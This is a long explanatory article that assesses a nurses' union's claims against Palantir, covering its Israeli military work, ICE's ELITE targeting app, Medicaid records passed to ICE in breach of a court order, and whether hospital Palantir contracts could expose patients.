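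Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in February 2024 that Israel's military and intelligence agencies were using four of the company's products, according to AFSC. Palantir also sells two of them, Foundry and the Artificial Intelligence Platform, to hospitals. Citing a biography of Karp, AFSC says Israel used Palantir's products in raids in Gaza that freed hostages and in its September 2024 attacks in Lebanon with exploding pagers and radios, which killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. Most were members of the armed group Hezbollah, but at least a dozen unarmed civilians died. AFSC's shorter fact sheet mentions the raids in Gaza but not the hostages.

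The union's allies make claims that go beyond this evidence. In NNU's August release, fatima mohammadi of the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights said Israel uses Palantir's technology to target Palestinians in Gaza for assassination, and Dani Noble of Jewish Voice for Peace said the technology enables genocide. The union itself said only that Palantir entered a partnership to support the war.

Much of the argument is about Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems that help choose targets. Palantir flatly denies any relationship to either, and AFSC reports the denial without offering evidence against it. In an April 2025 letter to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which published it as *Palantir response to allegations over its complicity in war crimes* (2025), Palantir also argued that both systems existed before it announced the partnership. This is a weak argument, because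 the company says in the same letter that it was working in Israel before the war. In May, replying to a United Nations special rapporteur who had repeated the claim that it was involved in the two systems, Palantir (2025) wrote, "Your allegations are wholly false."

AFSC instead points to a third system, Where's Daddy, which Israel used to detect when people it wanted to kill had entered their homes. Palantir did not mention this system in its denials and said it was "proud to support Israeli defense and national security missions in other programs". AFSC argues that this leaves open the possibility that Palantir powers the system. It does, but this is an inference from silence. Better evidence comes from Karp, who according to AFSC has acknowledged that his company is involved in killing Palestinians, "mostly terrorists" in his words. Palantir's support for Israeli military operations is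 therefore not in doubt, but it is not known which strikes its software contributed to, or how.

National Nurses United attributes the finding that Israel's war is a genocide to Israeli human rights organisations, the world's leading association of genocide scholars and a United Nations Special Committee, among others. Israel rejects the accusation. Palantir, in its April letter, called the matter "contested and unadjudicated" and objected to critics who treated it as settled. The bodies the union cites were judging Israel's conduct, so separate evidence would be needed to show what Palantir's software did. The union also has a professional reason to raise the war. It says that more than 1,500 health care workers have died in Gaza since Israeli forces invaded in October 2023.

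### Palantir's defence and its former employees

Palantir defends this work. In the letter published by BHRRC, it described support for the US military as one of its defining commitments and argued that a strong military defends civil liberties at home. It wrote that improving the armed forces' "ability to fight and win wars is, itself, a moral good". Karp defended the work for Israel in similar terms, asking "Do you believe in the West?" in a March 2024 CNBC interview reported by CTech.

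Palantir also told BHRRC that it assesses customers for human rights risks before work begins, reviews new uses of its products and builds privacy protections into them. It said it designs its software so that "the relevant subject matter experts ultimately make these highly consequential decisions".

HCA says much the same about Timpani. In both cases, a lot depends on the time and freedom given to the person making the decision. According to AFSC, Maven can identify 5,000 targets a day, and one Army corps has used it to cut the human part of a strike from six steps to two: deciding to act and acting. Palantir says it leaves those steps to people, but an officer with hundreds of suggested targets to review will have little time to examine each one.

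In May 2025, thirteen former Palantir employees, including engineers, managers and a member of the privacy and civil liberties team, gave NPR a letter condemning the company's work with the Trump administration. They said they had joined believing in a code of conduct under which the software should protect the vulnerable. "These principles have now been violated," they wrote. Palantir did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

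Thirteen is a small number for a company with about 4,000 employees, but Palantir asks most departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, and many of them own its shares, so they have reasons not to criticize it publicly. The passages NPR quoted are about the company's values and the administration's conduct, with little about how any particular contract works.

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Palantir's board in February 2026 to commission an independent review of the human rights risks in the company's Homeland Security contracts. The city's pension funds own Palantir shares. Levine wrote that Palantir's position in 2020 was to decline certain contracts because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement". He described its expanded work for ICE's deportation branch as a reversal of that position, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

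## ICE's ELITE application and the Medicaid records

The ELITE application has the closest documented connection to health records of any software Palantir supplies to ICE. ICE agents use it to find the homes of people they may be able to deport. ELITE stands for Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement, according to IBTimes UK. It became publicly known in January 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media obtained internal ICE material about it, including a user guide.

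### What an agent sees

ELITE marks possible deportation targets on a map. Agents can open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for the person's current address, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*. The dossier includes a name, photograph, date of birth and immigration file number, and the score runs from 0 to 100, according to Particle News' *Guide and deposition link ICE raids to ELITE targeting app*, a summary of 404 Media's reporting. Agents can filter the map by criminal record and other criteria, or draw a shape on it to select everyone inside.

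A score is useful because people move, and government databases often hold several addresses for one person. A health programme is a good source for the latest address because patients want to receive letters about their coverage. 404 Media found in the internal material, and again in the guide it published in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, that ELITE gets some of its addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of CMS. Other reported sources are the agency that handles green card and citizenship applications and a system called CLEAR, which may be a Thomson Reuters product. Fortune's *ICE allegedly uses Palantir tool tracking Medicaid data* (2026) described the health data specifically as Medicaid data. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security answered Fortune's request for comment on how ICE uses the tool.

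ICE officers also described ELITE under oath in an Oregon lawsuit, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse documents. In October 2025, officers went to Woodburn after ELITE flagged a neighbourhood there. They stopped a van taking a woman to work, smashed its window and pulled her out. They scanned her face with a separate app, which returned two different names. They detained her and about 35 other people that day, according to IBTimes UK. ICE later released her.

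Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote in February 2026 that officers had been "casting dragnets" over Oregon towns where they believed farm workers lived. The officers watched apartment buildings before dawn, scanned licence plates and stopped vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Kasubhai found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed in showing that ICE had made unlawful arrests without warrants.

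Palantir disputes that ELITE is a tool for dragnets. In a March 6, 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that ICE uses it to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. It called its own role "data integration", meaning that it helps ICE combine data sources the agency can already access. EFF replied that this account conflicts with the Oregon testimony and with the guide, in which ICE tells operators to turn off filters to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset".

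Both descriptions could be accurate. Each mark on the map may be a specific person ICE has some reason to look for, but an officer who sees all the marks can also pick the street with the most of them. Once there, officers may stop people who were never on the map. The woman in the van may have been one of those people, since officers who already knew whom they were arresting would have had less need to scan her face.

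### How Medicaid records reached ICE

CMS began passing Medicaid records to Homeland Security in early June 2025, according to the states that later sued. On July 9, after objections from inside the agencies, HHS and ICE signed an agreement giving ICE direct access to CMS databases. The databases held records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, ICE had a longstanding policy against using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, which states and hospitals had relied on when encouraging immigrants to enrol.

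A group of Democratic attorneys general sued on July 1, and by September the case covered 22 states. Officials and health care providers told the court that frightened immigrants were leaving Medicaid and avoiding emergency and preventive care. Nurses would see this harm, which can occur even if ICE never uses a particular patient's record.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who has the case in San Francisco, noted in his first order, on August 12, that several federal laws appeared to permit or even require such sharing. But he objected that the agencies had dropped a policy patients relied on without showing that they had considered the consequences. The states were therefore likely to prove that the change was "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which courts can overturn agency decisions. He barred Homeland Security from using the states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, including data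 it already had, until the agencies had completed a proper decision-making process.

The agencies told the judge in November that they had done so. On December 29 he allowed them to share six details: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data* lists them and gives January 6, 2026 as the date the order took effect. He continued to block the agencies from sharing anything else from the states' records because they had not explained what they wanted or why. A Homeland Security official called the ruling "a victory for the rule of law and American taxpayers", according to The Washington Times (2025).

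The permission covered only people "not lawfully residing in the United States". Chhabria wrote that data on citizens and green card holders was "off limits", and that if CMS could not separate the permitted records from the protected ones, it could not share any of the records. These passages appear in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which California and the other states filed jointly.

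The limits apply only to records from the 22 states. Texas, North Carolina and Louisiana did not join the suit, so Chhabria's order does not protect Medicaid enrollees in Austin, Asheville or New Orleans, three of the eight cities where nurses protested in August.

### The January 7 file

The day after the order took effect, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally. The government later told the states that CMS had, since the ruling, provided data on people its database listed as noncitizens. Selecting records that way was almost certain to break the order. The Washington Times noted that people without legal status are largely ineligible for federal Medicaid, though some can get emergency treatment through it, so a list of all the noncitizens in the database would include a great many green card holders and refugees.

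CMS also sent ICE records on refugees in Minnesota, some of whom turned out to be US citizens. Refugees are in the country lawfully, and the Minnesota Department of Human Services had told its members that the order prohibited CMS from sharing information about lawful residents.

The states did not know at first what CMS had sent. They asked the government to confirm that it would not share data on anyone with permission to live in the country, and listed groups ranging from green card holders to people with pending asylum claims. On February 6 the government answered that it believed it was complying, but that a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was legally present. It noted that even a green card holder could face deportation after a crime. The states replied in their motion that such a person remains lawfully present until an immigration case ends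 in a final decision.

On February 20 a government lawyer told the states that ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers use or used it in any operation. On March 13 he said that little had changed and that the records were still outside ICE's enforcement databases. He added that ICE could filter the records for people with final deportation orders and load only those. The states saw this as confirmation that the file also included people without such orders. On March 26 they asked Chhabria to enforce his ruling and to let them find out what ICE and its contractors had done with the records. Shortly before they filed, the government promised that ICE would delete everything it had received since the December ruling.

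At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until Chhabria clarified his order (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria warned that day that the government would no longer be able to use the records if it could not handle them carefully enough (*ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, an NPR story on LAist, 2026). In late May, after federal officials admitted that the January transfers had gone beyond what he allowed, he temporarily paused the sharing.

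### Deleted files and a Teams chat

In July the Justice Department told the court that, despite the pause, CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the January file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, a section chief in ICE's investigations branch, declared that staff had deleted the file once they discovered it and that ICE had not used it for law enforcement.

A day after that discovery, ICE searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had copies of the file from January. Briseno said he knew of no others, but that it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found "every possible variation of the file". He said ICE would keep trying to delete any copies it found.

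On July 16 the attorneys general revealed in a new motion that ICE had also passed the January data to Palantir. They had asked what officials did to make sure Palantir and other contractors had erased it. The government answered that ICE had shared the data over a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it from the chat. Anna Rich, a deputy attorney general of California, gave the court a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file.

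The government's answer did not establish that Palantir no longer had the data, because removing a file from a chat does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Palantir, however, told NPR that the dataset "was purged pursuant to government instruction". It also said that its employees use a customer's data only to help integrate and analyse it, and do not store it or use it for the company's own purposes. Palantir did not tell NPR when it received the file, when it deleted it or what its staff did with it in between.

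The reason for sending the data to Palantir is also unknown. Palantir maintains the system in which ICE keeps its case files, so ICE may have wanted help with the filtering the government lawyer described in March. That would fit his assurance that the data had not entered the enforcement databases, since a contractor can work on a file without loading it into the app officers use. But the states had repeatedly asked how ICE was handling the records, and the answers quoted in their March motion do not mention Palantir.

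The disclosure also casts doubt on part of Palantir's March letter to EFF, which said that other departments shared "limited data" with ICE under agreements and in line with privacy law. Two months before the letter, CMS had violated a court order by sending ICE a file on millions of people. Palantir may not have known this when it wrote the letter, depending on when ICE sent it the file, but it could no longer treat a data-sharing agreement as proof that the records were lawful to use.

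### The September hearing and after

In July the Justice Department asked Chhabria to widen his order so that ICE could receive data on potentially all immigrants without citizenship, a green card or other permanent status. The attorneys general replied that ICE should not get more Medicaid records when it could not identify the ones it already held.

Chhabria had planned an August hearing on the issue but ruled on September 3, a week after the nurses' protests. He decided that ICE could not have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about letting ICE have data on two groups with temporary permission to stay: people who came to the country as children and are covered by DACA, and people with Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants to people from countries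 in crisis. "I don't understand the magic of permanently in that context," he said of the government's position. "They are here lawfully."

The judge directed the two sides to agree on the order's scope. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* described him as unsure how the order should apply to people with DACA. As of early December 2026, no agreement or further ruling appears to have become public. The September decision narrowed what ICE may receive in future but did not settle what Palantir had done with the January file.

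### Did ELITE use improperly obtained records?

National Nurses United has described ELITE's connection to Medicaid in different ways. In February, it wrote that Palantir's technology let ICE "target, stalk, and arrest civilians using Medicaid data". In its preview of the August protests, it wrote that ELITE "identifies people for arrest using improperly obtained Medicaid data". On August 27, it added the words "in part".

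The February version is probably right. ICE's own material lists HHS as a source of addresses for ELITE, and EFF describes the Oregon testimony as covering HHS information "such as Medicaid data". Other HHS offices also hold immigrants' addresses, including the one that resettles refugees, so a reference to HHS alone does not prove that the records came from Medicaid. But HHS and ICE had signed an agreement to share Medicaid records for immigration enforcement, which makes CMS the most likely source.

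The word "improperly" is harder to support because it depends on which records ELITE used. From January 6, 2026, CMS could lawfully give ICE the six permitted details, but only about people without legal status. ICE could also use records from the 28 states outside the lawsuit, which Chhabria's limits did not cover. If ELITE's addresses from health records came only from these sources, the union's claim would be wrong.

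The January 7 file was certainly improper, and it is probably what the union had in mind, since the news that Palantir had received it broke six weeks before the protests. But no public document shows that anyone loaded it into ELITE. The evidence that ELITE uses HHS addresses doesn't show this either, because nearly all of it is too old. The Woodburn raid was more than two months before CMS sent the file, and 404 Media published its first report on the app within about two weeks of the transfer. ELITE must have been getting health department data from another source.

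One possibility is the data that ICE received in the summer of 2025, before the first injunction. Chhabria found that the agencies had probably broken the law in the way they began sharing it, so "improperly obtained" would be a fair description of the records from the states that sued, including Oregon. If officers in Woodburn used addresses from Oregon's Medicaid records that October, ICE was also violating Chhabria's August order not to use them. The states pointed out in March that the government's promise to delete data did not cover anything ICE had received before December 29. The union would have a better case if it relied on these earlier records, though nobody has shown publicly that they were in ELITE either.

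By adding "in part," the union acknowledged that ELITE draws on many sources besides Medicaid. That corrected a smaller problem, but the union was still asserting as fact that some of the records in ELITE were improperly obtained.

The government's denials deserve some weight, especially the specific statements in February and March that no officer's system contained the data, but they are not conclusive. The government also promised in March that ICE would delete the file, and copies were still on ICE computers in July. The government's lawyer also did not address data that ICE had received before the December ruling.

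Palantir told EFF that its platforms keep an "indelible audit log" of every interaction, starting with the loading of data. If ELITE works this way, Palantir could probably use the log to determine whether and when the January file or any of the earlier Medicaid records entered the system. The states asked the government for audit records of this kind in March, and the Teams transcript shows that they have obtained at least some.

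### The 500 babies and 6,000 children

In its preview of the protests, National Nurses United described the detention of about 500 babies and more than 6,000 children as part of "the cost of Palantir's technologies". The union does not give a source for either number or say what age it counts as a baby. The figures may well be accurate, but readers cannot check them or break them down by place, date or arresting agency, all of which would affect how many of the children Palantir's software could have helped to detain.

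The main problem is that the totals include children held by CBP. Palantir told EFF in March that it had no contract with CBP and provided it with no services. EFF, which wants Palantir to give up its work for ICE, accepted that the available evidence supports this. CBP can buy Palantir's software under the department-wide agreement signed in February, and Palantir wrote that it would consider such work, so this may have changed since. But the union should not have attributed CBP detentions up to March to Palantir's technology without evidence of some other connection.

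The dates are a problem too. The union counts from January 2025, but the earliest documented use of ELITE is the Woodburn raid in October. ICE may have started using the app some months earlier, but part of the count probably still comes from a period when agents did not have it.

A baby is normally detained along with a parent, so ELITE's role depends on how officers found the parent. The software played a direct part if officers went to an address it had given them, but not if they arrested the family at the border or when the parents reported for an immigration appointment. The union has not described a case in which ELITE led officers to a family with a baby. The Oregon case is the best-documented example of the app leading to arrests, but the published accounts do not give a number of children.

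The union could defend its claim by using "enabled" more loosely, to mean that Palantir helped with the detentions by running ICE's case-management system, where many of the detained families probably have a file. But the same would be true of most people ICE deals with, and it does not show that fewer children would have been detained without Palantir. ICE could estimate how many of the detentions involved ELITE by comparing the log of dossiers that agents opened in it with its records of detained families, but no such comparison is public.

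## Whether a hospital's Palantir system could expose its patients

The Medicaid records that ICE passed to Palantir came from a federal agency, but many nurses also fear leaks from the hospital itself. At the September march in San Francisco, Jennifer Lloyd and several other nurses told Gazetteer SF they worried that Palantir would collect sensitive patient data, including citizenship status, and share it with immigration agencies. "It's breaking confidentiality laws," Lloyd said.

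No case is publicly known in which data from an American hospital's Palantir system reached ICE. The campaigners' factsheet by Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee would be the natural place to cite one, but its authors wrote only of "a concern" that sensitive medical information could be used for deportations. The nurses' fear is therefore about what could happen, and it justifies removing the software only if four things are true:

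1. The hospital's Palantir system holds information that identifies patients.
2. Palantir, or another of its customers, could reach that information.
3. Immigration agencies could obtain it.
4. Patients would be safer if the hospital removed Palantir.

### What the systems hold

Some Palantir products clearly hold patient information. New York City's public hospitals allowed the company to work with "protected health information", HIPAA's term for health information linked to an identifiable person. At MaineHealth, the software looks for patterns in insurers' denials and compares the denials with the insurers' policies. MaineHealth credits the software with helping to overturn denials for thousands of patients, so it has almost certainly processed details of those patients' treatment. The Hospital for Special Surgery has a Palantir tool called Patient Card, which the factsheet describes as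 a single summary that follows a patient through her care.

Staffing tools need much less patient data. HCA says Timpani uses none, and even if it does use some, forecasting the number of patients does not require their names.

ICE could find someone with just a name, a date of birth and a current address, all of which hospitals routinely collect. Hospitals may not record citizenship, the detail the San Francisco nurses mentioned. Where they do, Pennsylvania state guidance lists immigration status as protected health information. California has also added it to the medical information that state law protects, according to Axios' *Immigration crackdown sets off alarms in hospitals* (2025).

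### Who can reach the records

Under HIPAA, a company that handles patient records for a hospital is a "business associate" and must sign a contract with the hospital. It may use or disclose the records only as the contract permits or the law requires. HHS requires the contract to make the company protect the records, hold its subcontractors to the same limits and report any use the contract does not allow. When the contract ends, the company must return or destroy the records if feasible. A company that discloses records without authority faces civil penalties, and in some cases criminal ones.

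A Palantir engineer who copied a hospital's patient list for ICE as a favour would be breaking the law. The hospital's agreement would not make this legal unless one of HIPAA's exceptions applied.

Palantir spokesperson Drew Messing told The Intercept that the company does not use or share hospital data outside the bounds of its contract. MaineHealth said that Palantir does not "own or control" its data and that the hospital system keeps full control over access. These statements cover who gives Palantir its instructions, but not how many Palantir employees can see patients' records while carrying them out.

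More is known about this in England, where the National Health Service uses Palantir's software for its Federated Data Platform. Three Palantir engineers have administrative access to a part of the platform that receives identifiable patient data, according to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*. They provide round-the-clock technical support and could see patients' details, though NHS England says they do not routinely look. As of June 15, 2026, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access. Anyone with access must pass security vetting. NHS England rechecks outside administrators' access every three months and inspects the activity logs monthly.

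NHS England's published data protection assessment had wrongly listed only its own staff as having access to identifiable data. NHS England admitted the error after the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on patient confidentiality, raised concerns. The adviser could not verify that the engineers' access was necessary, according to Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*.

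American hospitals may give Palantir more or less access than it has under the English arrangement, in which the customer controls the data and a few Palantir engineers can open it. But MaineHealth's statement would be just as true of an arrangement like that.

Another customer is much less likely to be able to see the records. ICE and a hospital can both buy Foundry without seeing each other's data, much as two firms can use the same accounting program. Another customer would get the hospital's data only if the hospital shared it or someone copied it. Logs within the platform might not record every copy, because customers sometimes send files to Palantir by other means, as ICE did when it shared the January Medicaid file in a Teams chat.

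The New York contract also allowed Palantir, with the hospitals' permission, to remove identifying details from patient records and use what remained for purposes other than research. The Intercept noted that such clauses are common in contracts involving health data. The factsheet suggests that this clause appears in Palantir's other hospital contracts too, but it cites only New York's. It objects to the clause because someone could work out whom the records describe.

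Re-identifying anonymous records is a real danger to medical privacy, but it would be a roundabout way to find people for deportation. To identify the patient in an anonymous record, ICE would normally need to match it with a second dataset that already contained names and often addresses. The clause matters more when a hospital leaves Palantir. HIPAA's duty to return or destroy records applies to identifiable information, so the company might be able to keep records it had already stripped of names. It is not known whether the New York hospitals ever gave permission for this.

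### What an immigration agency can demand

HIPAA allows hospitals to give patient information to law enforcement without the patient's consent in certain situations, such as when they receive a judge's order, a warrant signed by a judge, or a subpoena from a judicial officer or grand jury.

A hospital may also answer an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without going to a judge. HHS requires that the information be relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry, that the request be specific and no broader than reasonably necessary, and that information without names would not serve the purpose.

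Officers can also ask a hospital for help identifying or locating a suspect, fugitive, material witness or missing person. The hospital may then give them only a few details, but these include the person's name, address, date and place of birth, and Social Security number, which are most of what an agent would need to find someone. It is less clear whether this exception covers ordinary deportation cases, since being in the country without permission is generally a civil matter. However, ICE has long used "fugitive" for people who stay after a final deportation order.

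These exceptions permit hospitals to disclose information but generally do not require them to, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) pointed out. A hospital that complies with a request must usually disclose only the minimum necessary, though it can reasonably rely on the officer's word about how much is necessary.

To enter a hospital's treatment areas without its consent, ICE agents need a search warrant signed by a judge, according to another law firm, Epstein Becker Green. An administrative warrant, which ICE officials sign themselves, is not enough. Agents can enter a lobby or car park without a warrant.

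Many federal agencies can use an administrative subpoena to seek sensitive records without a judge's advance approval or probable cause, according to *No Warrant, No Problem* (Ayoub and James, 2026). If the recipient refuses, the agency can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. In November 2026, a judge ordered New York City to comply with a federal subpoena for information about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter, according to Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026).

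Lawyers describe the rule for hospitals differently. *HIPAA shields patient data from ICE* (Shryer, 2025) quotes Iliana Peters, who once helped run HHS's HIPAA programme, as saying that an ICE administrative subpoena is not sufficient "on its own". *ICE at Health Care Facilities*, a guide for providers, treats such a subpoena as enough. HHS's guidance is closer to the guide's position, provided the subpoena meets the three conditions. Peters may have meant only that a hospital must check those conditions first.

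The Justice Department's subpoenas for records of gender-related care are the closest recent test of how courts treat federal demands for hospital charts. Courts in Colorado, Maryland, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington blocked or limited them, while a federal judge in Texas supported one for a Rhode Island hospital's records, according to the Miami Herald (2026). In the Maryland case, Judge Julie Rubin wrote that the demand appeared to have no purpose "other than to intimidate and harass", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks DOJ Subpoena for Hospital Records on Gender Care* (2026). But a federal appeals court sided with the government over a subpoena to Rhode Island Hospital, according to Law & Crime. These cases show that a hospital has a real chance of resisting a federal demand but could still lose. They are only a rough guide to immigration subpoenas, which rest on different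 legal powers.

An agency could also try sending its demand to Palantir. HHS's sample contract lets a business associate disclose patient information when the law requires it. The company's duty to report to the hospital covers disclosures the contract doesn't allow, so the hospital might not hear right away about one the law required. Hospitals can add a clause requiring Palantir to notify them before it responds to a demand, which would give them time to go to court.

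### One patient and three records

Suppose a woman without legal status has her appendix removed at a Texas hospital that schedules its nurses with Timpani. Emergency Medicaid, which covers urgent treatment for some people whose immigration status bars them from full coverage, pays the bill.

Palantir helped create the staffing record. Timpani might forecast 24 patients on a surgical ward one night and recommend six nurses. If HCA's description is right, the roster would count each patient without including a name or address. The Department of Homeland Security could still demand the roster. In January 2026 the department subpoenaed employee records from Hennepin Healthcare in Minneapolis, two days after a protest over immigration agents in its hospital, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *ICE subpoenas worker documents from Hennepin County’s public hospital* (2026). But from a roster,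 the department would mainly learn about the nurses, some of whom may be immigrants.

This would be different if the hospital also used the tool to assign patients to nurses, as Monica Gonzalez says HCA does. An assignment list has to identify patients, if only by bed number, and someone with access to the hospital's other records could match the bed to a name.

A patient's chart contains her name, address and diagnosis, and perhaps her place of birth. The hospital keeps the chart in its electronic health record, which at HCA comes from MEDITECH. ICE could seek the chart with a warrant or a subpoena, or ask the hospital for the few details it is allowed to give to help locate someone. None of this involves Timpani. If the hospital also used Palantir's software to fight insurance denials, parts of the chart might be in that system too, and ICE could try to get them from Palantir.

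The patient's insurance claim involves the records most likely to reach ICE. To get emergency coverage, she gives the state her address. The state reports information about enrollees and their claims to CMS, which can share it with ICE. Texas, where she lives, did not join the lawsuit over Medicaid data, so Judge Chhabria's order does not limit what CMS shares with ICE about her. If she lived in California, CMS could still share six details, including her address and immigration status. ICE could then load the address into ELITE, where an agent would see it on a map.

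Palantir is involved in this last route only after the information has reached ICE, and the hospital's own Palantir software plays no part in it.

### Whether removing Palantir would help

The main weakness in the nurses' argument is that the only documented transfers of health records to ICE began at CMS, and no hospital can stop them by changing its software. If the hospital had cancelled its Palantir contract a week before the operation, CMS would still have received the same information and could still have sent it to ICE. The factsheet lists the New York hospital contract and the Medicaid transfers together under the heading "Healthcare data is being used for immigration enforcement", which makes them look more closely connected than they are.

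Removing Palantir would not protect a patient's chart from a subpoena to the hospital or stop staff from helping an immigration agent in person. In January 2025, staff at Elmhurst Hospital in Queens first refused to let an ICE agent in. After a call from their supervisor, a hospital police officer and an administrator took the agent upstairs to serve a patient with a notice to appear in immigration court, according to an internal report obtained by Gothamist. Better front-desk training would do more to prevent this than changing suppliers.

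Where the software holds identifiable records, cancelling the contract would still mean that one fewer company had access to them and could receive an agency's demand for them. The benefit would be larger if the hospital did the work itself, because a replacement company would probably need much the same information, and HIPAA would allow it to answer the same demands.

### Contracts the public cannot read

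The nurses have a good answer to part of this objection because nobody outside the hospitals can tell how large the remaining risk is. New York's appears to be the only American hospital contract with Palantir whose terms are public. The terms came out because the hospitals belong to a public body and AFSC filed a records request. Private systems such as HCA and MaineHealth generally don't have to answer such requests.

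Nurses in Maine have pressed this complaint hardest. Janel Crowley, a nurse and union board member, told reporters at the May press conference that MaineHealth had a "secret contract" and had refused to explain how it was using patient information, according to a story carried by Bangor Daily News. MaineHealth had by then denied the nurses any details, according to O'Brien's *Nurses Protest Palantir's Sweeping Attacks on Working People Across the Globe*, an article for the state's labour federation. The hospital system rejected their concerns again in a letter on July 13, according to National Nurses United's *MaineHealth management refuses to cut ties with Palantir*.

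Nine days later, MaineHealth published its statement. It answered one of the nurses' main questions by saying that it uses the software only for insurance denials, and added that Palantir's technology plays no part in clinical decisions. But MaineHealth did not release the contract or say how many Palantir employees can see patients' records, whether Palantir may use records stripped of names, or what the company must do if ICE sends it a subpoena.

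HCA denied in the Cardinal & Pine story that Timpani uses patient data. It could settle most of the concern about the tool by backing this up with a list of the data fields Timpani receives. HCA could publish that list without revealing prices or anything else that matters to its competitors.

The English case supports the nurses on this point. NHS England's public assurances were incomplete until an official outside body questioned them. Secrecy leaves patients relying on assurances from organisations that have an interest in keeping the contract, though it is not evidence of a leak.

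### A supplier that also works for ICE

The nurses also argue that a hospital should consider its supplier's other customers. Meg Sinclair, a nurse at Maine Medical Center, said in the July release that there was no reason to believe another company "couldn't provide the same services Palantir does".

Palantir has strong reasons not to pass hospital records to ICE secretly. If caught, it could lose much of its health care business and face prosecution, and ICE can get addresses from CMS anyway. But Palantir earns far more from the government than from hospitals. If Homeland Security sent it a questionable subpoena for a hospital's records, it would have to decide whether to contest a demand from one of its own customers. A supplier with no immigration contracts would find it easier to refuse. This conflict of interest is the best reason to treat Palantir differently from its competitors,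 though no such subpoena is publicly known.

The nurses also have reason to doubt that the government would enforce HIPAA firmly. HHS oversees compliance, and one of its agencies, CMS, sent Medicaid records to ICE in violation of a court order. HHS is also a Palantir customer. Its chief information officer, Clark Minor, spent 13 years as an engineer at Palantir, according to the factsheet. None of this shows that HHS would ignore a violation by the company, but patients might reasonably want protection that does not depend on HHS alone.

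### Patients who stay away

Fear of exposure can harm patients even if their records never leave the hospital. Beth Haroules of the New York Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that people must be able to seek care without worrying that the government will receive their medical information or immigration status. Someone who puts off treatment for an infection because of that worry can become seriously ill.

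Immigrants may be avoiding care. Axios reported in October 2025 that some health facilities were seeing "dramatic drops in caseloads". According to LAist's *What ICE can and can't do at White Memorial hospital* (2026), families questioned in November 2026 whether it was safe to go to the Los Angeles hospital after federal agents blocked its ambulance entrance and detained two protesters. According to an NPR story carried by WNYC, the states suing over Medicaid data argued in July that each new violation made it harder to reassure patients that their records were private.

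These accounts are evidence of fear, but weak evidence of how much care people are missing. A drop in caseloads could have several causes, and the accounts include no visit numbers or comparison between immigrants and similar patients who had no reason to fear ICE. A useful study would track missed appointments in both groups before and after a known event, such as the news that CMS was sharing Medicaid records.

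Missed care is even harder to connect to hospital software. Patients have more obvious reasons to be afraid, including agents at the entrance and the Medicaid transfers. Many of the nurses marching in San Francisco did not know whether their own hospital used Palantir, so few patients are likely to know. Patients' fear would be a reason to remove the software only if the software were keeping them away, and none of these accounts shows that it is.

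The campaign could also lead patients to misjudge the risk of seeking care. A patient who hears that Palantir uses health records to find immigrants may avoid her hospital even if it uses Palantir only to schedule nurses. Another may assume that a hospital without Palantir is safe, although her address could still reach ICE through Medicaid. Hospitals and states are already unsure whether to warn patients about the Medicaid data, according to the factsheet. To warn patients accurately, nurses would need to distinguish the Medicaid records, which ICE has received, from the hospital's own records, which ICE is not known to have obtained through Palantir.

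## Why the union chose Palantir

The broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar asked Cathy Kennedy, one of the union's presidents, why nurses cared enough about Palantir to protest across the country. "Number one, everyone trusts a nurse," Kennedy said. She added that nurses care for their communities as well as their patients, and that Palantir had no place in government, hospitals or communities. Her answer explains why nurses speak out, but it would apply to many other companies. The order of events better explains why the union chose Palantir. The union was already fighting hospital AI when federal agents killed a nurse in Minneapolis in January 2026, and Palantir worked for both hospitals and ICE.

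### The reasons nurses gave

Many nurses described protest as part of their job. "Nurses are advocates first," one nurse told Alvarez. In a February release from National Nurses United, Blaine Walke, who works in the endoscopy unit of an HCA hospital in San Jose, called pointing out injustice a "personal and professional responsibility." Nurses are trained to speak up when a patient is at risk. The union extends that duty to anyone whose health is threatened by government policy, and most of its case against Palantir depends on this broader duty.

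Nurses also talked about what immigration raids do to the people around them. Jamie Brown, another of the union's presidents, said they had witnessed "the fear and desperation of our patients and neighbors", according to National Nurses United. Emily Wilder, a cardiac intensive care nurse in Portland, Maine, said "We don't care how you got here, we just care that you heal", according to O’Brien's *Nurses March on Susan Collins Office, Demand Vote Against ICE Funding*.

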